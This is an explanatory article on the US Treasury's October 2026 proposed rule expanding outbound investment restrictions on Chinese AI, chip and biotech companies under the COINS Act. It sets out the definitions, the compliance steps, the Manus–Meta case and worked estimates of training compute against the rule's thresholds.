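# The proposed US rule on investment in Chinese AI and chip companies (October 2026)

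## What Treasury proposed, and which rules apply now

On 22 October 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule that would widen American limits on investment in foreign companies working on artificial intelligence, semiconductors and other technologies with military uses. China is the main target. The rule would ban some investments and require investors to report others. It would carry out the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (the COINS Act), which became law in December 2025, and replace regulations in force since 2 January 2025.

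The proposed rule is not yet in force. Treasury is taking public comments until 7 December 2026 and must issue a final rule by 13 March 2027. The existing rules stay in effect in the meantime, and the new rule would not apply retroactively, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury's Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026). The existing rules are in Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the official compilation of US agency rules, and the proposed rule would add a new Part 851. The draft, the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), would also add applicability dates so that Part 850 continues to govern what investors did while it was in force. For example, the current rules will still apply to a deal closed in November 2026, whatever the final rule says.

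### How outbound investment control works

The United States has two older tools for keeping sensitive technology away from rivals. Export controls restrict goods, software and technical know-how leaving the country, so a chipmaker may need a government licence to sell an advanced processor to a Chinese buyer. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, reviews a small subset of inbound investment deals, mostly mergers and acquisitions that could give a foreign owner control of an American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026).

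Neither tool is designed for an American fund that buys a stake in a Chinese chip designer, because no controlled product has to cross the border and no foreigner acquires anything in the United States. Some members of Congress have wanted to close that gap since 2016. They tried in 2018, when Congress rewrote CFIUS's powers, but business pressure and other policy concerns helped to weaken or remove the provisions on outbound investment, and Congress tightened export controls instead.

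The Outbound Investment Security Program bars US persons from making some covered investments, called prohibited transactions, and requires them to report others, called notifiable transactions, to Treasury. US persons include citizens and permanent residents, entities organised under US law, and anyone physically in the United States. The ban is meant for technologies that pose an acute security risk, and the notice requirement for those that pose a lower risk. Under the current rules, nearly all covered quantum computing deals are banned, while some covered AI and chip deals are banned and others only have to be reported, according to *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale.

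Investors read the program's definitions, investigate the company they want to invest in, and decide for themselves which tier the deal belongs to, or whether the program covers it at all. Treasury does not approve deals in advance. Even in the notice tier, investors don't need permission, and under the COINS Act they have up to 30 days after the deal is complete to file the report. Congress considered two other approaches that the program does not use. One was an outbound version of CFIUS, which reviews transactions one at a time, and some people called it a "reverse CFIUS". The other was a bill that relied on sanctions against particular companies.

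This arrangement spares investors a wait and Treasury a backlog of files, but it makes investors liable if they judge wrongly. Treasury imposed its first penalty in July 2026, on a company that had failed to report a subsidiary's investment.

Few investments go through the notice tier. US Treasury counts about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, or about five a month, from venture capital firms, asset managers, investment banks and individual investors. The number may be low because Americans have mostly stopped investing in these Chinese sectors, because lawyers have structured deals to fall outside the definitions, or because some investors are not reporting. Treasury evidently does not rule out non-reporting, since it says it has been monitoring investments that were "potentially prohibited or not notified".

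When Treasury wrote the current rules, it said it was aiming at investments likely to convey both capital and "intangible benefits". An American venture firm that takes a stake in a young company, for example, usually also brings contacts, managerial skill and some credibility with customers and later investors. The 2023 executive order that began the program treated such benefits as something a rival government could exploit. The exception for publicly traded securities fits with this aim, because someone who buys listed shares through a broker doesn't make introductions for the company or sit on its board.

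Supporters put the premise more strongly. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told the Associated Press that capital can speed up military capabilities as surely as technology transfer can (*US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, ABC News, 2026). The program rests on this premise, which is an assumption rather than a measured result, and the two-tier design would make little sense without it.

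### From executive order to statute

President Biden started the program on 9 August 2023 with Executive Order 14105. The order described the advance of "countries of concern" in sensitive technologies as an "unusual and extraordinary threat", the wording that lets a president use emergency economic powers. It named one country of concern, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), and three technology areas: semiconductors and microelectronics, quantum information technologies, and AI.

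Treasury took more than a year to turn the order into regulations. According to its chronology, the department issued the final rule on 28 October 2024, published it on 15 November and put it into effect on 2 January 2025, less than three weeks before Biden left office. The Trump administration kept the program and, in its "America First Investment Policy" of February 2025, told Treasury to consider adding biotechnology. In August 2025 the president continued the national emergency on which the order depends.

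Before the COINS Act, the program rested on an executive order that any president could revoke and an emergency that would lapse unless the president renewed it each year. The act, part of the annual defence bill that became law on 18 December 2025, gave the program a statutory basis by writing its two tiers into the Defense Production Act of 1950. HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026) interprets this express authorisation as a sign of bipartisan worry about American capital flowing to countries of concern. The act did not immediately change investors' obligations, because Congress left those changes to new Treasury regulations.

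The whole act expires on 18 December 2032, seven years after enactment, unless Congress extends it, according to the general provisions collected in CustomsMobile's *Statutory Notes and Related Subsidiaries* (2025).

The law also requires a notice regime but only permits bans. The statutory text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 8521* (2025) says the Treasury Secretary "may prohibit" investments in prohibited technologies. For notifications it uses "shall" and sets a 450-day deadline, which falls on 13 March 2027. If the Secretary chooses not to ban an investment in a prohibited technology, it falls into the notice tier by default. Treasury's press release, reprinted by Newsroom America as *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026), describes the law as directing the Secretary to do both, but the statutory text makes only the notice regime mandatory.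 A future Secretary could relax the ban on some technology through another rulemaking, while abolishing the notice tier would take an act of Congress.

Under the act, Treasury should choose the least burdensome rule that meets its objectives, as far as practicable. It must let people ask confidentially for non-binding feedback on whether a deal would fall under the ban. It must also report to Congress on notifications and enforcement by June 2027 and every year after that. Congress authorised $150 million for each of two fiscal years for this work, but the money must also be appropriated before Treasury can spend it.

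The act also gives the president a separate sanctions power to stop Americans buying significant amounts of shares or debt in certain foreign companies that have Chinese ties and significant operations in the defence or surveillance sectors. The October proposal implements only the part of the act that deals with bans and notices, not this sanctions power.

### What Congress required and what Treasury chose

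Some of the proposal's wider scope comes directly from the statute. Congress added Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries of concern, and the proposed rule does the same. Congress also listed two sectors that the 2023 order had not: high-performance computing and supercomputing, and hypersonic systems, meaning vehicles and weapons that travel at more than five times the speed of sound. Treasury kept discretion over the technical parameters in each sector, and so over which activities would be banned and which would require notice.

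The extra countries probably matter less than the length of the list suggests. *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*, a memo from the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, notes that comprehensive sanctions already restrict American dealings there. Russia may be the exception. ABC News noted that its inclusion came days after President Trump waived sanctions on the country following a diesel deal with Vladimir Putin. If sanctions on Russia loosen further, the outbound program would still restrict investment there in the listed technologies.

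In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed Venezuela among the countries the act added, but the statute names it only "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros". After Maduro's arrest, Cleary Gottlieb's lawyers wrote that it remained to be seen how Treasury would apply the provision. *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing Treasury's fact sheet, that the draft keeps the reference to Venezuela under Maduro, but that Venezuela does not meet the definition today. Investors can therefore leave it off the list for now.

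Treasury's proposal goes beyond what the act requires. The act lets the Treasury Secretary add technologies beyond its five sectors after consulting congressional committees and taking public comment. Treasury used that power to add biotechnology, which it would place in the ban tier. The program already covered AI, but the act doesn't require Treasury to treat all AI alike. The proposal would drop the current tests based on a system's end use and training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it) and ban investment in any covered company that develops any AI system.

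*Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, identifies these two decisions as the biggest expansions in the draft. The firm's analysts had expected Treasury to put biotechnology in the notice tier at first, so that officials could learn where the risks lay, and to ban investment in at most a few niches with clear military uses.

Law firms disagree about how much the proposal would change. Wiley describes "modest changes" to the technologies and countries covered, within a framework that stays the same, while WilmerHale calls the proposal a major expansion. Wiley has a point about the framework, since the two tiers would remain and investors would still classify their own deals. But "modest" is hard to reconcile with the AI provisions, because a fund that can now invest in some Chinese AI developers by filing a notice would lose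 that option.

In response to comments, Treasury could restore an AI threshold in the final rule, shorten the biotechnology list, or move parts of that list to the notice tier. It could not drop Russia or hypersonics unless Congress changed the law.

### Why the draft refers to "super intelligence"

The proposed rule's central AI provisions use the term "super intelligence system", or SI system. The term comes from Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, about three weeks before the proposal appeared. The order directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents.

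Trump had tried out the name at the United Nations General Assembly the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*).

The order uses "superintelligence" much more broadly than AI researchers, who usually mean a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. It borrows the definition of AI already in federal law. Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and make predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. A spam filter would arguably qualify. So the phrase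 "super intelligence system" in the proposed rule doesn't mean that Treasury is concerned only with the most powerful models.

Treasury's draft widens the program by removing the thresholds and defining "SI system" broadly. The new name does not widen it by itself. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, describes the order's immediate effect as linguistic and warns organisations that they will have to manage two vocabularies for what may be the same systems. Investors already have to do this because the order leaves existing regulations unchanged, so Part 850 still uses "AI system" while the draft of Part 851 uses "SI system".

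The terminology could change again. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days (until 28 November 2026) to submit proposed legislation with a federal definition of super intelligence and possibly changes to the statutory definition of AI. Congress would have to pass any such change.

### The timetable and the order of checks

The dates below show where things stand on 5 December 2026.

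| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2025 | Current rules (Part 850) take effect | In force |
| 18 December 2025 | COINS Act becomes law | In force; Treasury must write regulations to carry it out |
| 22 October 2026 | Treasury issues the proposed rule (Part 851) | Proposal only |
| 7 December 2026 | Public comments close | Next step |
| 13 March 2027 | Statutory deadline for the final rule | To come |
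| Not yet set | Final rule takes effect and replaces the current rules for new deals | To come |
| 18 December 2032 | COINS Act expires unless Congress extends it | To come |

The final rule may well take effect after 13 March 2027, because the act also requires Treasury to give investors a reasonable time to comply. A deal that closes this month needs checking only against the current rules, but one that might be delayed until the spring or summer of 2027 is worth checking against both the current and the proposed rules, since a stake that only has to be reported to Treasury today could be illegal by the time the deal closes.

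Under either set of rules the investor works through the same checks, and it makes sense to take them in this order:

1. **Investor.** Is the buyer a US person, or a foreign company or fund that a US person controls? A wholly foreign buyer is generally outside the program, although an American executive who directs its deal may not be.
2. **Target.** Does the company have the specified ties to a country of concern? A Chinese address is the obvious sign, but ownership or control from China can be enough.
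3. **Technology.** Does the company work on a listed technology, and does that work fall under the ban or the notice requirement? The current rules and the proposal differ most here.
4. **Deal type.** Is the transaction of a kind the program covers, such as buying equity or forming a joint venture, or does an exception apply, as it does for publicly traded shares?
5. **Filing.** If the deal is notifiable, the investor reports it to Treasury. If it falls under the ban, no filing will cure it, and the investor has to stay out.

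## Who must comply, and which foreign companies are covered

The rules apply to US persons abroad, so an American angel investor living in Shanghai has the same duties as a fund in New York. They also apply to an American company's foreign branches, because a branch is legally part of the company. Anyone physically in the United States is a US person too, so a Korean fund manager who signs a deal during a week in San Francisco counts as one for that week, although the manager's employer in Seoul does not.

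The current definitions come from *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, which the US Treasury issued as a final rule in October 2024. The draft keeps those that fit the COINS Act, so most of the concepts below would carry over into Part 851.

### Foreign companies and funds that a US person controls

A foreign subsidiary is not a US person, so without further rules an American company could make a banned investment through a subsidiary in Ireland, for example. Treasury therefore requires the American owner to take "all reasonable steps" to prevent the subsidiary from making any investment that a US person could not make. The owner must also report any investment by the subsidiary that would be notifiable if a US person made it.

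The rules call such a subsidiary a controlled foreign entity, meaning a foreign company or fund whose "parent" is a US person. Anyone who holds more than half of an entity's votes, or more than half of the voting power on its board, is its parent. A fund's general partner and a pooled fund's investment adviser also count as parents. A Cayman Islands fund advised by a Boston firm would therefore be a controlled foreign entity even if all its money came from investors in the Gulf.

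Ownership often runs through several companies. Suppose an American company owns 60% of an Irish company, which owns 40% of a Singapore business, and the American company owns another 15% of the Singapore business directly. Because the American company is the Irish company's parent, the whole 40% counts toward its stake. Its total is 55%, so it is responsible for the Singapore business. If it owned only half of the Irish company, only half of the 40% would count, and its total would be 35%, which is too little for control.

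An American owner is not automatically liable when a controlled foreign entity makes a prohibited investment. Treasury looks at whether the owner took reasonable steps to prevent it, including making compliance agreements with the subsidiary, using its shareholder rights, training staff, and writing and testing internal controls. An owner with 90% of the votes who never mentioned the rules to the subsidiary's managers would struggle to show that it had taken such steps. The owner must report notifiable deals regardless of the steps it took, so it needs a way to learn of the subsidiary's investments in time to file.

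### American executives at foreign companies

Suppose a Dutch company has no American owners but has an American chief financial officer. The company can invest in a Chinese chip designer without breaking the US rules, but the officer must still follow them herself. The current rules bar US persons from "knowingly directing" certain deals by foreign persons that US persons could not make themselves, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*.

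A US person directs a deal if they have the authority to make, or substantially take part in, the foreign company's decisions and use it to order, decide on or approve the transaction. Officers, directors and others with executive responsibilities have that authority, even if they share it with colleagues, so one American director's vote on a board of nine can be enough. An American analyst who builds the valuation spreadsheet normally lacks that authority and may keep working on the deal.

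The executive must also know that the deal would be prohibited for a US person. "Knowing" includes some cases in which she should have found out.

She can protect herself by recusal, which means taking no part in the deal. The current rules list what she has to avoid:

- taking part in the approval process, including by making a recommendation
- reviewing, editing, commenting on, approving or signing the deal documents
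- negotiating with the target or another party to the deal

Abstaining from the final vote is therefore not enough if she has already marked up the term sheet. The company may, however, go ahead without her.

All of this currently applies only to prohibited deals. If the Dutch company's investment is notifiable rather than prohibited, the American officer can negotiate and sign it without telling Treasury. According to Rhodium Group, the draft would require American executives at foreign companies to personally notify Treasury of any notifiable deal they knowingly direct. The Dutch company itself would still not have to file.

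Rhodium's analysts expect this to complicate recusal. At present the officer only has to identify prohibited deals. Under the draft she would also have to identify notifiable ones, and then either step aside from a deal she may lawfully approve or send Treasury information about her employer's business. Her employer may object to the disclosure, and a confidentiality agreement with the target may bar it. She also has to decide early, because recusal covers negotiations and documents as well as the vote. At that stage the company may not know enough about the target's technology to classify the deal.

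The wider bans would add to the problem. An American who runs a European drugmaker can stay out of an occasional Chinese chip deal without much trouble, but under the proposal she might have to stay out of every equity investment in Chinese companies working on the listed biotechnologies, which could be a large part of her job. Rhodium's analysts mention a concern that the rules will turn American staff into liabilities for foreign employers. Some companies may well decide it is simpler to put a non-American in charge of Chinese deals, or of the whole company.

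### Which foreign companies are covered today

An investor subject to the rules next checks whether the target is a covered foreign person. A covered foreign person must have both a specified tie to a country of concern and work involving a listed technology. A bakery in Shanghai, for example, is not covered because it does not work on a listed technology.

The easiest cases are companies organised under Chinese law, including the law of Hong Kong or Macau. A company organised elsewhere is treated the same way if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China. The current rules define the principal place of business as the main location from which managers direct, control or coordinate the company's activities. A Cayman Islands company whose executives run it from Beijing meets that test.

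A company is also covered if persons of a country of concern together hold at least 50% of its votes, its board's voting power or its equity. Any one of the three is enough, so a company is still covered if founders who are such persons have sold most of the shares but kept most of the votes. These persons include the Chinese government, Chinese companies and permanent residents of China. Hong Kong is part of the country of concern, so a British banker with permanent residence there would seem to count. Chinese citizens count wherever they live, unless they have a US green card.

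The threshold for the required tie to China is slightly lower than the threshold for control by a US investor. In a venture split exactly in half, the Chinese partner's share is enough to establish that tie, but the American partner does not have voting control and may have no duty to supervise the venture's investments.

A company with no Chinese owners can also be covered. The current rules treat a company as a covered foreign person if it draws more than half of its revenue from covered Chinese companies in which it has an equity or voting interest, a board seat or a contractual power over management. The same applies to more than half of its net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. For example, a German holding company would be covered if three covered Chinese chip subsidiaries supplied 25%, 20% and 10% of its revenue, a total of 55%. An investor tests each measure separately,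 so 30% of revenue and 30% of operating expenses can't be combined to pass the 50% threshold. A Chinese company's share counts toward the total only if it amounts to at least $50,000 a year on the relevant measure.

This parent test matters for startups, which may have hardly any revenue. Many Chinese technology companies have a holding company in the Cayman Islands and employ their engineers through a Chinese subsidiary. If the subsidiary does the listed work and its salaries make up most of the holding company's operating expenses, the holding company is covered.

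### What the proposal would add

The COINS Act mostly keeps this definition, but Cleary Gottlieb notes two differences. For individuals, the act names only members of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee and other political leaders of a country of concern, while the current rules count every citizen and permanent resident. The act also adds foreign persons "subject to the direction or control of a country of concern" and leaves Treasury to define the phrase.

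Treasury's draft would cover any entity subject to the "control or direction" of a Chinese person, according to Rhodium's analysts. A Chinese person can be a government body, a company, a citizen or a permanent resident. An entity meets the test if such a person can direct its management through voting shares, by contract "or otherwise". The current rules already have a similar test for control by governments, so a company that Beijing can direct by contract is a person of a country of concern even if the state owns no shares. The draft would extend this approach to control by private Chinese companies and citizens.

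This is in some tension with the statute, which refers to direction or control by a *country* of concern and treats individuals more narrowly than the current rules do. If an ordinary Chinese citizen's power over a company is enough to meet the control test, Treasury has used that test to bring back many of the people Congress left off the list of individuals. Commenters can raise this obvious objection before 7 December, though Treasury can respond that Congress told it to define the phrase "direction or control".

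Investors would find a control test harder to apply than a percentage. They can see a 50% stake on a list of shareholders, but to find a power to direct management they'd have to look through shareholder agreements, board rules and licences. A right to appoint the chief executive is clear enough, but a veto over the sale of the company or the issue of new shares is less clear. Minority investors commonly have such a veto, which protects their money without letting them run the business. It would help if the final rule specified whether it counts as control.

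The draft also widens the definition of "principal place of business" to include the place where a company conducts its main business activities, even if its formal headquarters is elsewhere. Rhodium's analysts expect the new rule to cover many Chinese biotech firms registered in the Cayman Islands.

The effect is probably smaller for AI and chip companies, because the parent test already covers many offshore holding companies that spend most of their money through a Chinese subsidiary.

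### One ownership chain under both sets of rules

An invented company shows where the two versions differ. Lumen develops AI in Singapore, where it is organised and where its managers work. Assume that its technology is on the list under both sets of rules. Its shareholders are:

- Harbour, a Cayman Islands holding company, with 45%
- a Hong Kong fund, with 10%
- European investors, with 45%

A Shanghai company owns 60% of Harbour, and a Japanese investor owns the other 40%.

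The investor starts at the top of the ownership chain. The Shanghai company owns more than half of Harbour, so Harbour is itself a person of a country of concern, and its entire 45% stake in Lumen counts. Adding the Hong Kong fund's 10% brings the total to 55%, so Lumen is covered today. A common mistake is to multiply the stakes down the chain. That would count only 27% (60% of 45%) through Harbour, or 37% with the Hong Kong fund's stake, and the investor would wrongly conclude that Lumen is not covered.

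If the Shanghai company sells some of its Harbour shares and keeps 45%, Harbour no longer counts as Chinese by ownership. Even if the investor attributes a proportionate share of Lumen to the Shanghai company, that share is only about 20%, or 30% with the Hong Kong fund's stake added. Whether Lumen is covered then depends on other facts.

| Facts | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai company owns 60% of Harbour | Covered: 55% Chinese ownership | Covered: 55% Chinese ownership |
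| It owns 45% of Harbour and has no special rights | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| It owns 45% of Harbour, and a contract lets it appoint Lumen's chief executive and set the budget | Not covered, unless the Chinese government is behind the contract | Covered: control or direction |
| It owns 45% of Harbour and has no special rights, but Lumen does most of its work through a subsidiary in Shenzhen | Covered only if the subsidiary does listed work and accounts for over half of Lumen's revenue, income or spending | Covered: main business activity in China |

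The draft rule would make the clearest difference where a Chinese shareholder holds influence by contract. A Chinese shareholder can now reduce its stake in a company to below half, keep its influence by agreement and still leave the company open to American investment, which the draft would no longer allow.

### Manus, Benchmark and Meta

The best-known test of these definitions is Manus, an AI agent launched in March 2025 that browses the web and writes reports. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was a Chinese startup founded in 2022, with offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark led a funding round for the company, reportedly of $75 million, at a valuation of about $500 million.

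On 9 May 2025, the news site Semafor reported that Treasury was examining Benchmark's investment in Manus. It also reported that Benchmark's lawyers had cleared the investment, partly because Manus used other companies' AI models rather than developing its own. Rhodium's analysts write that Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved to Singapore. Treasury has not published a finding. Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty* identifies a July 2026 penalty against a company called Amidi as the program's first, so Treasury had not penalised Benchmark before then.

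In summer 2025 the startup rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it at the end of December for more than $2 billion. Chinese authorities soon opened an investigation, although Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). Beijing blocked the acquisition in April 2026 on national security grounds. Less than two months later it announced new rules on Chinese companies' investment abroad (Lim and Loo, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, 2026).

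By then Meta had owned Manus for months and had to separate the two businesses. *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that Meta barred Manus staff from its internal data systems from the beginning of June. Manus's founders were looking for $1 billion to buy the company back, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). On 11 August Manus told some users that it would delete the data they had generated since the Meta purchase, and gave them until 23 August to save copies.

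Manus was operating independently again by early September, under its original founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) describes its ownership as unresolved and mentions talk that Tencent, the Chinese internet group, could become the largest shareholder.

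### Would the new definitions have covered Benchmark's investment?

The proposal is not retroactive, so it could not affect Benchmark's purchase. That leaves open whether the draft would cover the same deal if someone made it after the final rule took effect.

On the facts of spring 2025, the proposed rule would very probably cover Butterfly Effect. The company still had its Beijing and Wuhan offices, and if most of its work went on there, it would meet the new test for principal place of business. But the current rules may already have covered it. If the founders ran the company from China, its principal place of business was already there under those rules. If Chinese subsidiaries did listed work and accounted for most of the spending, the parent test applied. And if the founders and other Chinese shareholders held half of the votes or equity, the ownership test applied too.

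This makes the move to Singapore a less convincing explanation for Treasury's difficulty. The rebranding came in the summer, after Benchmark had invested and Semafor had reported the inquiry, though some of the legal restructuring may have happened earlier. The lawyers' argument about technology looks like the stronger defence. Whatever its ties to China, a company is outside the program if its work is not on the list, and in 2025 it was debatable whether an agent built on someone else's model was on it. The draft's broad definition of an SI system, which Rhodium's analysts say includes agent software, would weaken that defence considerably. For a deal like Benchmark's, that could matter more than any change the draft makes to the definition of a Chinese company.

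An investment made after the move would be harder to cover. The Chinese staff were gone and the business was in Singapore, so the main-activity test would place the company there. Rhodium's analysts think Treasury probably widened that test to prevent another Manus, but it would cover only a company that moved its headquarters and left its engineers in China.

The control test would have a larger effect. On Rhodium's reading of the draft, it covers Manus if the founders can direct its management and are Chinese citizens without American citizenship or green cards, however small their combined stake. Under the current rules, a company is not covered if Chinese holdings of its votes, board power and equity are each below half and none of the other tests applies. Treasury's departure from the statute would also matter most here. If the final rule counted only direction by the Chinese government,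 Chinese companies or political leaders, a startup like Manus could leave China, bring in enough non-Chinese shareholders and accept American investment again.

It would stretch the test a long way to treat Beijing's success in undoing the Meta deal as evidence that the Chinese government directs Manus. The power to block a sale, which Washington also has, doesn't by itself let a government choose a company's managers or set its budget. A Tencent stake in Manus would be more straightforward evidence. Tencent is headquartered in Shenzhen, so its whole stake would count towards the 50% threshold today, and under the draft a smaller holding could be enough if it came with the power to direct management.

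## Deciding whether a company's AI work is covered

Once an investor knows that a target has the specified ties to China, the investor checks what the company makes. If it makes AI, coverage under the current rules depends on what the AI is for and how much computing power was used to train it. Under the proposed rule, as WilmerHale summarises it, the company would be covered if it develops any kind of AI system.

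### The current test

Part 850 defines an AI system broadly, and CustomsMobile's *AI system* (2024) reproduces the definition. The first half covers machine-based systems that take in data about real or virtual environments, use automated analysis to turn it into models, and use those models to classify, predict, recommend or decide. The second half adds "any data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on such a system. A language model is therefore an AI system, and so is a phone app or warehouse robot that runs on one.

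Meeting this definition has consequences only if the company's system also meets at least one of the tests below. The ban column is based on a comparison by the law firm Pillsbury.

| Test | Ban | Notice, if no ban applies |
|---|---|---|
| Military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance | The company designed the system only for such a use, or intends such a use | The company designed the system so that it can serve such a use |
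| Cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a system to find its weaknesses) or control of robots | No ban | The company intends such a use |
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations |

Some cases in the first row depend on the difference between designing a product for a use and intending it for that use. Suppose a company makes video-search software for shopping malls. If it also intends to sell the software to the police for mass surveillance, Americans may not invest, even if malls bring in nearly all the revenue. If the software has features that would suit mass surveillance but the company has no plan to offer it for that purpose, Americans may invest but must report it.

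An investor has to infer a company's intentions from sales presentations, government tenders and customer lists. While the rules were in draft, the US-China Business Council (2024), which represents American companies doing business in China, asked Treasury to clarify "intended use" and "exclusive use" and to give specific examples of banned systems. The final text kept both concepts.

The compute test looks more objective. The general ban starts at 10²⁵ operations, and the ban on models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, starts at a tenth of that. Training Evo 2, an American model with 40 billion parameters, on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA took roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations. If a Chinese company had trained the same model, an American could not invest in that company, whereas a language model trained with the same amount of compute would normally require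 only a notice.

### Estimating training compute

Developers often don't publish their training compute. Many do publish the number of parameters, which are the adjustable values inside a model, and the number of training tokens, which are the short pieces of text or other data that the model learns from. These two figures give a rough estimate:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

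The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

For example, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.4 × 10¹²), or about 1.0 × 10²³ operations, which is right at the notice threshold.

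If the company discloses its hardware instead, an investor can multiply the number of chips by the operations each one performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds to estimate the total operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, passes 10²⁵ operations after about 29 days. The calculation should use the speed the chips actually reached in training, because the maximum speed on a data sheet can be more than twice as high.

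Neither estimate is exact. The formula leaves out some smaller amounts of computation and covers only the main training run. Developers now often add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results, and they seldom publish enough to calculate how much computation that stage used. This uncertainty doesn't matter for most models, since the general thresholds for notice and ban are a factor of 100 apart, but it could change the result for a model estimated at just under 10²⁵.

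### What the draft would ban

Rhodium Group's analysts read the draft's definition of an SI system as covering anything that runs on a model. Their examples are agent software (programs that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks), humanoid and industrial robots, autonomous vehicles, and drones.

The current definition is already nearly as wide as the draft's, since its second half includes software and hardware that run on a model. A delivery drone with a vision model, for example, is already an AI system. The tests in the table have kept most such products out of the program, and the draft removes those tests. Comparing only the two definitions would therefore understate how much changes.

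The draft would at least settle an existing uncertainty about robots. Part 850 requires notice for AI intended for the "control of robotic systems" but, as Rhodium's analysts point out, never defines the phrase, so it is unclear whether a robot vacuum cleaner or a car that steers itself on the motorway counts. Under the draft, a company that develops the model inside either product would fall under the ban.

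The same is true of much office software. In its 2026 supervisory framework, the OCC, an American bank regulator, applies the term "Super Intelligence" to systems that banks use for credit decisions, fraud detection and customer service. The framework does not apply to outbound investment, but a Chinese company that trains a model to detect stolen credit cards would very likely be developing an SI system.

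### Three companies under both sets of rules

The first company below is real and the other two are invented. We assume that all three have the required ties to China, and that none intends its systems for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

| Company | Estimated training compute | Current rules | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI, judged on its Kimi K2 model | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | Notice | Ban |
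| A maker of small robot-control models | 9 × 10¹⁹ | Notice | Ban |
| A company that fine-tunes Kimi K2 for booking hospital appointments | 1.9 × 10²⁰ for its own training | Probably neither | Depends on what counts as developing |

Moonshot, a Beijing lab, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 as an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its parameters. Moonshot gave its size as about 1 trillion parameters and its training data as 15.5 trillion tokens. But Kimi K2 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which only some of the parameters work on any one token, in this case about 32 billion. The formula needs that smaller figure:

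6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.0 × 10²⁴

This is about 30 times the notice threshold and less than a third of the ban threshold. An investor who used the full trillion parameters would calculate 9.3 × 10²⁵, nine times the ban threshold, and would wrongly reject a lawful deal.

The test applies to any system a company develops, so Kimi K2 alone doesn't settle whether an American may invest in Moonshot. Moonshot built Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by training K2 on roughly 15 trillion more tokens. The two runs together used about 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations, still under the threshold. A model with twice K2's active parameters and twice its training tokens would need four times the compute, about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and would by itself put the whole company off limits. An investor considering Moonshot now would also have to check its newer models.

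The robot company trains a model with 300 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of camera images and arm movements. Training takes 9 × 10¹⁹ operations, about a thousandth of the notice threshold, so the amount of compute alone would not require the investor to file. The investor must still file because the company intends the model to control robots.

A deal of this kind led to the penalty against Amidi, an American company. In April 2025 a Chinese fund that Amidi controlled invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI and robotics, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). Treasury treated the investment as notifiable. Its announcement doesn't identify which test Noematrix met, though the most likely one is control of robots. Under the draft, Amidi would have had to take all reasonable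 steps to stop the fund from investing.

The hospital-booking company is the hardest to classify. It fine-tunes Kimi K2, which means it continues the model's training, using 1 billion tokens of its own records. The fine-tuning takes 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, far below any threshold. But the finished system also builds on Moonshot's original training of Kimi K2. If that training counts too, the total is 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations and the investor has to file.

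Treasury dealt with this problem in the 2024 rule, in response to commenters who said that many technology firms build on other companies' AI rather than developing their own. According to an article in the National Law Review, Treasury emphasised that the rule would reach only those who develop AI systems, and added a carve-out for "customizing, configuring, or fine-tuning a third-party AI model". The carve-out has conditions, so an investor can't assume a company qualifies just because it describes its work as "fine-tuning" in a pitch deck. If the booking company meets the conditions, an investment in it is outside the program today.

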